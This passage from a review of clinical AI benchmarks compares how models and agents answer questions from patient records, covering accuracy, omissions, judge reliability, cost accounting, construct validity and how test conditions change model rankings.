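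| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Drop in points | Overcommitted | Overabstained | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 4.8 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 70.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 8.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 5.7 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 80.0 |
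| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 12.3 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 65.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to the leaders on accuracy, but about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited step. It also consulted only 69% of the required record sources, while the other systems consulted 81% to 90%. A source counts as consulted if the agent queries the right table for the right patient and period, even if it then misreads the result. Consulting more of the required sources doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Kimi K2.7 Code consulted the most, 90%, and had an accuracy of 66.5%.

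One case shows how far an agent's process and its verdict can diverge. A patient with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, was in the hospital with confusion caused by liver failure. The agent had to decide whether the record established a trigger for the confusion and whether staff had checked the likely ones. One plausible trigger was that the patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the toxins behind the confusion. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and Scale AI explains that nobody had sampled it for infection, the most dangerous possibility. The right verdict was therefore "lack of data".

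Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, and seven of those claimed infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the missing test and took no prohibited step, but answered "no". DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the right verdict without completing any of the five required steps.

Every system overcommitted more often than it overabstained. The published rates imply that 150 of the 750 cases call for abstention, so a system that never abstained could still reach 80% accuracy. Asking again is a poor way to catch mistakes. Five systems each tried 148 of the cases three times, and they gave the same wrong verdict every time in 13.5% to 20.9% of those cases, depending on the system.

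Citation support had no positive relationship with accuracy across the 16 systems. It averaged 96.5% for models in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 87.7% for those in Anthropic's Claude Code. Scale AI attributes the difference to the scaffold rather than the model, but each company's scaffold ran only that company's models, so differences in training could also explain it.

### Omitted facts in BRIE

Cahoon and colleagues call their benchmark BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs). They describe it as "living" because software can generate new questions from new records, so the test can be updated as models and hospitals change.

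To make the references, Gemini 2.5 Pro first turns a patient's earlier notes into a list of dated facts and removes duplicates. It then reads the list together with the doctor's admission note and writes a question the doctor might have asked, an answer and the supporting facts. The admission note shows what mattered to the doctor, but the answer must come entirely from the earlier facts.

Fifteen physicians reviewed the results, with two assigned to each question. They judged 83.7% of 675 questions clinically relevant and 89.8% of the answers complete. A question could enter the final set of 508 if only one reviewer accepted its answer. Requiring both would have left 308, so reasonable doctors could dispute a fair number of the reference answers.

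Fact recall, the share of reference facts in the model's answer, measures retrieval and writing together. Even the best combination of model and method left out about a fifth of the reference facts. The models rarely fabricated facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the patients' records supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers.

Omissions were most common when the evidence was spread over several visits. Recall was lower on questions that required combining evidence than on questions with a single source, by 12 percentage points when prompts were filled with recent notes and by 20 points for the agents. Recall was also lower for long-term conditions and disease progression (67% to 68%) than for imaging and diagnostic tests (76%). For example, when asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two alcohol-related episodes but omitted two more recent admissions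 with normal lipase. A doctor reading this might too readily blame the patient's new pain on pancreatitis.

How far back the supporting facts lay in the record mainly affected methods that rely on recent notes. When the oldest supporting fact was more than 180,000 tokens back, their recall fell by 16 points with prompts filled to the model's limit and by 25 points with prompts capped at 180,000 tokens. The methods that search the record showed no significant drop.

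The next table gives estimated costs and recall for Claude Opus 4.7. The recall figures come from the study's supplement, which gives 79% for recent notes, while the main text gives 78%.

| Method | Input tokens | Cost per question | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent notes, up to the model's limit | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to $5.00 | 79% |
| Recent notes, capped | 180,000 | $0.90 | 77% |
| Single search by meaning | 50,000 | $0.25 | 80% |
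| Agent | 25,000 | $0.13 | 71% |

Many patients' records don't fill the largest prompt, so the average saving is smaller than the table suggests. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that the single search would save about $837, or 86%, over the whole benchmark compared with filling the prompt. The agent's real cost is probably higher than $0.13, because the estimate is based on 250 output tokens for every method, while an agent also writes a plan, its reasoning and draft answers. At $25 per million output tokens, another 5,000 tokens would roughly double the cost.

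### When the reference or the judge is wrong

Different sets of evidence can support the same answer. One result from last month may show as convincingly as five from the past year that the pneumonia patient's creatinine hasn't risen much, but an agent that retrieves only that one will score poorly if the reference lists all five. An agent may also take a sensible step that the original doctors didn't. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) has a separate category for valid actions with no recorded outcome and doesn't automatically treat them as errors.

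Cahoon and colleagues measured how much relying on a single reference answer can affect scores. Physicians accepted at least one additional interpretation for 87 of 100 sampled questions, such as one covering a different period. Scoring each response against the reference that suited it best raised fact recall by 12 percentage points and moved one combination of model and method from tenth to fourth place. The 12 points are an upper estimate of how much a single reference unfairly lowers scores, because taking the best of several scores can never lower the result.

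The model that selects a benchmark's reference evidence may already have the answer. BRIE's generator writes the answer and selects its supporting facts together, using an admission note that the tested models don't see, so it can include a detail that seems important only in light of that note. The generator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also one of the tested models and had the highest fact precision, at 64%. This could partly be because it includes a similar amount of detail in both roles.

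Missing entries complicate every measure because, as *PatientFlowSynth* notes, an agent may report something as absent after an incomplete search. CliniCARE-Bench addresses this explicitly in its CT and MRI scenario, where an agent that finds no imaging orders is correct to answer "no" only if the list of orders for that stay is complete.

A model that checks another model's work can miss information that is in the source and report it as absent. *EviSearch* (2026) extracts data from clinical trial papers rather than patient charts. In one version, a value counted only if a second model could reproduce it, and 53% of the values that this rule rejected were correct.

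Judges also disagree about what an answer contains. In BRIE, the model that compares answers with references had Cohen's kappas of 0.51 and 0.60 with two human annotators on fact recall. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The humans reached only 0.61 with each other, so the judge isn't much worse than a person, but small differences in recall deserve caution. In the hospital study, a simple automatic grader also rejected eight correct answers because they used a polite negative or the phrase "not described", which wasn't on its list of accepted wordings.

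In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 helps create the reference verdicts, is one of the models tested, and does much of the evidence scoring. The verdict score is an exact match, which limits this conflict of interest. When GPT-5.5 graded 200 reports twice for whether they covered the required findings, its decisions matched 97.9% of the time, so its grading is consistent but could still be biased. For process scoring, a panel of five judges disagreed on 16% of the criteria, and the worst disagreements often involved rules that experts had also found unclear.

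### Charging for tokens, rounds and unfinished sessions

An agent's cost depends on everything it processes, which can be far more than its final prompt. Each round normally sends the whole history to the model again. If the first prompt has s tokens and every round adds r, the total input after n rounds is:

total input = n × s + r × n × (n − 1) / 2

With s = 5,000, r = 4,000 and n = 10, the total is 230,000 tokens, although the last prompt has only 41,000. Providers often cache the repeated part and charge less for it, so Scale AI counts only uncached input plus output. Where the cached share was uncertain, it gives a range, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 63,000 to 582,000 tokens per case.

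Rounds and tool calls are hard to compare across scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 had a median of 17 rounds and 28 tool calls, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 22 rounds and 16 calls. One scaffold may group several calls into a round, and calls made through a command line may not be counted. The scaffold can also greatly change how many tokens the same model produces. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a median of 5,051 output tokens in one scaffold and 21,876 in another, with no significant difference in accuracy.

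Extra reasoning may not be worthwhile either. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's effort from low to high increased its output by 72% but its accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is well within the noise. Preparation also uses resources, and Haghifam and colleagues report separately what it takes to build and maintain their agent's memory of each patient.

Benchmarks differ in how they score sessions that end without an answer. Park and colleagues give them zero, and CliniCARE-Bench treats a missing verdict as wrong, while *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) treats incomplete runs as unavailable. If an agent finishes 80 of 100 sessions and answers 64 correctly, its accuracy is 64% when unfinished sessions count as wrong and 80% when they are excluded. Excluding a session is reasonable if a server failed, though running it again is better. If the agent used up its budget or produced unreadable output, the session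 should count as a failure.

The cost of failed sessions belongs in the total as well:

cost per correct answer = cost of all sessions / number of correct answers

Synthetic Hospital reports averages of 145,000 input tokens for a failed session and 60,000 for a successful one. At those rates, the agent with 20 unfinished sessions would use about 120,000 input tokens per correct answer. Leaving out the unfinished sessions would omit more than a third of the tokens and lower that figure to 75,000.

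## What a benchmark score says about clinical use

A hospital choosing a model can look up benchmark scores, but it needs to know how well the model will work with the hospital's own patients. Whether the scores help depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as depression or intelligence. Skill with patients' records is also a construct, because researchers see only a model's answers to particular questions.

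### How a test can miss the ability

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two standard ways for a test to fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. One assessment found that the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s, fully covered only six of the nine official criteria for depression and left out agitation. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores depend on something other than what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading speed.

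A clinical benchmark can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, and its scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to that ability. If the ability is answering questions from patients' records, a benchmark that supplies a curated evidence package doesn't test the search. A benchmark with self-retrieval does, but a badly documented tool may lower the score of a model that reasons well. Exact label matching also creates irrelevant differences in scores when it accepts "acute kidney injury" but penalizes the synonym "acute renal failure".

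Validity also depends on the claim. Leaving searching out of a package doesn't matter if the claim is only that a model can interpret evidence. Messick and another testing theorist, Michael Kane, therefore treated validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score. Kane writes out the argument from the score to the conclusion and checks every step. Few language model benchmarks would pass such a check easily. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found weaknesses in nearly all.

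### From package scores to patients' records

Suppose a model scores well on evidence packages, and a hospital concludes that it will do well with patients' records. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. Points go to good answers.
2. The test's questions and patients resemble the hospital's.
3. In use, the model will get evidence as good as the package.
4. Good answers lead to better care.

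*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between evaluation and deployment to unstated assumptions of this kind rather than to poor benchmark design.

Scores usually reflect the quality of the answers when questions ask for a recorded fact, such as the time of a phosphate test. They are less reliable when questions ask what will happen next, because the answer marked correct is whatever the doctors did, whether or not it was wise. Open-ended answers are also hard to score fairly against a single reference, as Cahoon and colleagues found.

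Benchmark patients and questions often differ from those in a hospital. In Park and colleagues' synthetic charts, 12.6% of diagnoses are circulatory, compared with 1.4% in a simulated general population, because exam writers favor instructive cases. Exams also rarely include questions without an answer, though real charts often lack the needed fact. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) found only three knowledge-based benchmarks that accept "insufficient information" as an answer.

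A model that searches for its own evidence may find better or worse evidence than a benchmark package provides, depending on who made the package. Xiang and colleagues selected evidence that supported the known answer, and scores fell by about 11 points when the models had to search for it themselves. Wu and colleagues' 24-hour packages left evidence out, and the two strongest models gained about two points from searching. Because a package score can overstate or understate how well a model does when it searches, a hospital can't correct every score by subtracting a fixed amount.

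The link between good answers and better care is the hardest to test, because a benchmark doesn't include a doctor using the answers. Gong and colleagues cite randomized research in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. Few studies of medical agents address this link. Fan and colleagues found that most of the 557 studies they examined relied on public benchmarks, simulations, past data or small expert reviews, and that researchers measured effects on clinical work less consistently.

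Zhang, Jeong and colleagues conclude in *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) that benchmarks should be used only to identify candidate models, never to justify deployment. They point out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients.

### Exam questions matched to real notes

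Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers should validate benchmarks before using them to rank models. They examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% of studies used public benchmarks based on medical exams. Exam boards spent decades refining these exams by observing human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume the exams work the same way for language models.

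They tested MedQA, the benchmark of licensing exam questions, against records from a large academic medical center. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they found 10 progress notes in which a doctor had written that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then measured how often each model was right on the exam question and on the matched real cases. They also calculated α, the model's accuracy on real cases whose exam question it had answered correctly:

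α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

If a right exam answer guaranteed a right decision, α would be 1. A useful comparison is the model's accuracy on real cases whose exam question it got wrong. Alaa and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from the others if every question has the same number of matched cases. With m as accuracy on MedQA and r as accuracy on all the real cases:

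accuracy after a wrong exam answer = (r − m × α) / (1 − m)

For JSL MedLlama, this is (0.37 − 0.61 × 0.49) / 0.39 ≈ 0.18.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | After a right exam answer (α) | After a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
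| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues compared α with accuracy on all the real cases, saw little improvement, and concluded that a right exam answer doesn't strongly predict real performance. But the cases behind α are included in all the real cases, so this comparison understates the relationship. The last two columns show that four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate on real cases after a right exam answer as after a wrong one, so the exam does seem to measure something relevant for these models.

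Other results support the criticism better. No model scored above 56% on the matched cases, even when it had answered the exam question correctly. Exam scores also didn't show which model was best. The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is about zero, and GPT-4 came second on the exam but second to last on the real cases.

Some of this drop has little to do with medical knowledge. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real notes. MedQA also offers answer options, which the real cases lacked, and every model's exam accuracy fell as the number of options rose. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of options and the longer, messier evidence. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching by answer may be a poor measure of similarity, since two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. Because the models are old, the experiment is better evidence about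 MedQA than about current models.

### Knowledge and practice benchmarks

Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, which they found by searching four databases up to August 2025. They classified 21 as knowledge-based (mostly exam questions), 15 as practice-based (such as patient conversations or tasks in a record system) and 3 as hybrids. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge-based benchmarks and 45% to 69% on the practice-based ones. They conclude that exam scores are misleading evidence of clinical readiness and that autonomous use isn't yet justifiable.

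The size of this gap is doubtful. A more detailed table in the same review lists best scores of roughly 61% to 79% on four exam benchmarks, well below the headline range. In that table, the Spanish exam benchmark HEAD-QA and the agent benchmark MedAgentBench have almost the same best score (69.2% and 69.7%).

The scores also come from different models, with GPT-4 tested on MedQA, Claude 3.5 on MedAgentBench and o3 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. HealthBench's 60% is a score on a grading rubric, so subtracting it from an exam accuracy makes little sense. Gong and colleagues report low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks.

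The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The lowest practice score, 45.8%, is for DiagnosisArena, which uses 1,113 complex cases from medical journals. Practicing physicians averaged about 20% on it, so the model's score is little evidence that it is worse than doctors in practice. Some of the practice scores are also out of date. *Cura 1T* reports that by July 2026 the best general model completed 93.7% of MedAgentBench tasks, which is above the headline range for exams.

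Comparing two forms of the same cases is more informative. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% with written vignettes to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations. Zhan, Ravenda and their colleagues also found losses when models had to question a patient. There is good evidence that obtaining the facts is a separate difficulty, but the contrast between 84–90% and 45–69% can't show how large it is.

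### The case for evidence packages

Packages make errors easier to interpret. If a package contains all the deciding evidence, a wrong answer must come from how the model used that evidence. An agent's wrong answer may come from a failed search. In the coverage formula, a complete package sets c to 1, so the score measures a alone. Because Hager and colleagues had given an older model laboratory values and their normal ranges, they could show that it misread the values.

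Benchmarks that supply a curated evidence package also cost less to run. Wu and colleagues' agents made 5 to 10 model calls per question, while a package needs one. Gong and colleagues list low cost and reproducibility among the reasons benchmarks dominate medical evaluation.

The gain in reproducibility from a curated evidence package can be modest. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same set of answers in all five runs for 74.9% of Wu and colleagues' text questions with the package and 70.8% when it searched. For multimodal questions, the figures were 41.6% and 29.7%, though some answers differed between runs only in wording. Packages help more clearly when another group repeats a test, because the group can reuse the exact prompts without rebuilding the agent's tools.

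Some deployed systems also assemble the context for the model. If a hospital's software always gives the model the last 24 hours of the record, the right test is one that supplies evidence by the same rule. A self-retrieval test would measure a skill the model never uses in that hospital.

A self-retrieval score also partly measures the scaffold. In Lee and colleagues' tests, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 20% to 50% when it could run Python code on the retrieved data, a larger gap than the one between many models. A hospital that buys a finished agent gets its scaffold too, so it needs the combined score. But if the hospital plans to run the same model with its own tools, the published score may be a poor guide.

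These arguments support using packages for development and initial screening. A model that misreads a short, complete package will probably struggle with the same evidence scattered across a chart. But screening can reject a model that would have done well, because rankings sometimes change with the test condition.

### When the best model changes

The clearest reversal is in Park and colleagues' patient diagnosis task, where each model works with the same 100 patients in three conditions:

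| Model | Supplied chart, single answer | Supplied chart, agent | Self-retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 |

A buyer would reject Llama 4 Scout based on the first column alone but choose it based on the last. Searching didn't cause this reversal, because Llama 4 Scout already ranked first when it worked as an agent with the chart supplied. Its lead over GPT 5.3 shrank from 0.133 to 0.053 when both had to search. The scoring may also favor agents that copy diagnoses from the chart, so the result is weak evidence that Llama 4 Scout is the best of the three at diagnosis.

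Another change occurred in ranking relevant chart sections, where GPT 5.3 scored slightly higher than Mistral Large with a supplied chart (0.826 to 0.820) but much lower with self-retrieval (0.674 to 0.796).

The models' ranking was more stable on Wu and colleagues' text questions. Among the three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.6 came first, GLM-5.2 second and Kimi K2.6 third in both conditions.

Simple arithmetic explains when an order will hold. For two models A and B:

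A's new lead = A's old lead + (A's gain − B's gain)

On diagnosis, Llama 4 Scout started 0.151 behind GPT 5.3 but gained 0.340 to GPT 5.3's 0.136, which put it 0.053 ahead. On the text questions, Opus 4.6 led GLM-5.2 by 7.3 points with curated evidence. When the models searched for themselves, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points and GLM-5.2 gained 0.7, so Opus 4.6 stayed ahead. But Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.6 Sol by only half a point with curated evidence, and Sol overtook it when both searched. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 kept their order, but the 0.4-point gap between them with curated evidence is too small to show which model is better.

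A package score can therefore help to choose between models whose scores are far apart, provided that changing the condition affects them similarly. It is much less useful when the effects are large and uneven. In Ravenda and colleagues' test on journal cases, models lost between 25 and 36 points when they had to ask their own questions, and GPT-6 Luna fell from first place to third.

When models have close scores, their ranking can change with the prompt, even within one condition. In a pilot with 75 items per task, Park and colleagues tried several prompts for patient diagnosis. Mistral Large scored 0.699 with instructions to reason in steps, higher than GPT 5.3's 0.676 with a plain prompt. When both models got the step-by-step instructions, GPT 5.3 was slightly ahead again.

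### What physicians' scores depend on

Benchmark results often include physicians' scores for comparison with a model's, but physicians' scores also depend on what they could see and do during the test. In Hager and colleagues' study, hospital doctors who were given all the case information averaged about 89% on common abdominal diseases. In Nori and colleagues' study, generalists who had to request the findings scored 19.9% on difficult journal cases. Most of that difference probably comes from the cases and the test rules rather than the doctors' ability.

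In Synthetic Hospital, seven physicians averaged 0.664 on patient diagnosis across 13 patients, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89. The best of 10 models averaged 0.732 when it answered from a supplied chart, but over 200 patients. Park and colleagues don't say what the physicians were shown, so it isn't clear which test condition their scores should be compared with. Comparing their average to the 0.841 that GPT 5.3 scored with self-retrieval would be misleading if the physicians had no search tools, or had less time than they would take with a real patient.

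The physicians' scores on the other tasks show how much the scoring matters. They averaged 0.888 at picking out relevant chart sections, better than any of the 10 models. On summaries they averaged 0.051, while the models scored between 0.385 and 0.550. The reference for a summary lists about 19 key findings, so 0.051 is roughly one finding per patient. Physicians who can find the relevant sections can surely name more than one fact from them. They may have written brief summaries, as they would for a colleague, or the scoring software may have missed their shorthand. Either way, they probably lost points for a style that works well on a ward.

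Researchers often use written cases to set a clinician baseline. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated it for accuracy, safety, communication and suitability to local conditions. This is a fair comparison of written answers to the same text, but it leaves out things clinicians do in a clinic, such as examining the patient or asking another question.

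Health researchers studied this problem before language models existed. In a 2000 *JAMA* paper, John Peabody and colleagues compared three ways of measuring doctors' care. Actors trained to play patients visited the doctors and reported what the doctors did. The doctors also answered written vignettes about the same conditions, and the researchers reviewed the charts from the actors' visits. The doctors scored highest by the actors' reports, lower on the vignettes and lowest by chart review. One reason for the low chart scores is that doctors don't write down everything they do, so a benchmark that judges doctors only by their charts may underestimate them.

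The vignettes matched what the actors saw more closely than the charts did, which supports using vignettes to measure doctors. They may not work as well for measuring models. A doctor who can solve a written case has usually also learned to question patients and read charts, because medical training teaches these skills together, but a language model can learn to answer exam questions without ever having searched a record.

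### Matching the test to the use

At a growing number of hospitals, clinicians can type questions about a patient into a chat window in the record system, as Cahoon and colleagues describe. To give the model evidence, the software can fill the prompt with recent notes, search the record once, or let the model search repeatedly.

Even two systems that each search once may differ in fact recall, depending on how they search. Compared with using recent notes, searching by meaning raised recall by 6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3 points for GPT 5.4 Nano. Searching by keyword lowered it by 3 points for Haiku and 7 points for Nano. A hospital therefore needs to know how an assistant searches before it can choose a relevant test.

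| Use | Who or what selects the evidence | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor pastes in a case summary | The doctor | Curated input, with summaries that doctors wrote before they knew the answer |
| A chat assistant receives recent notes | A rule based on date | Full-record input with the same length limit |
| A chat assistant searches once per question | A search program | The same program on complete records |
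| An agent reviews a chart | The model | Self-retrieval with the hospital's own tools |
| Software issues a daily risk warning | A fixed data feed | Curated input from the same feed at the same time of day |
| A chatbot interviews a new patient | The model and the patient | A simulated patient who reveals facts only when asked |

The stage of care has to match as well. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends specifying the intended use and then testing the model at the same clinical stage with the same sources of information. In Wu and colleagues' brain bleed case, the agent found the bleed by following up a pending order for a CT scan, which existed because a clinician had already decided that the patient needed one. An agent that reviewed the chart an hour before the order would not have had that clue. Success in this case is therefore good evidence for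 a tool that helps after the first orders, but weak evidence for one meant to warn doctors earlier.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts benchmarks into three levels of autonomy, from single skills through tool use and dialogue to operating a whole clinical system. It recommends reading the results for each level separately, because a model that does well on fixed inputs may fail once it has to call tools or keep track of a long record, and an average over all levels would hide this.

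*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers a formal way to check whether a benchmark is enough for a particular decision. Let E(s) be the benchmark evidence about a system s, and D(s) the right decision about deploying it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if, for any two systems s and s′:

E(s) = E(s′) implies D(s) = D(s′)

Benchmark results are enough to choose between systems only if two systems with the same results never call for different decisions. Consider the two agents from the earlier example that both score 70%. One finds the evidence for 80 of 100 questions and answers 65 of those correctly. The other finds it for 50 and answers 45 of those correctly. If a hospital's software supplied all the evidence, and the agents used the additional evidence equally well, their expected accuracies would be about 81% (65/80) and 90% (45/50). The hospital should then choose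 the second agent, but the 70% scores don't show this difference. A benchmark would show it by separately reporting how often each agent finds the evidence and how often it answers correctly when it does.

Hospitals can also check whether a public benchmark predicts results on their own patients. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run these checks themselves and publish only the validation scores, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Cahoon and colleagues' method could supply some of the questions, since it uses software to write them from a hospital's own notes. They generated a second set of questions from admissions two years later without further work by clinicians, and it was about as difficult as the first. But both sets came from Stanford, so a hospital where doctors write notes differently would still need its own clinicians to check a sample.
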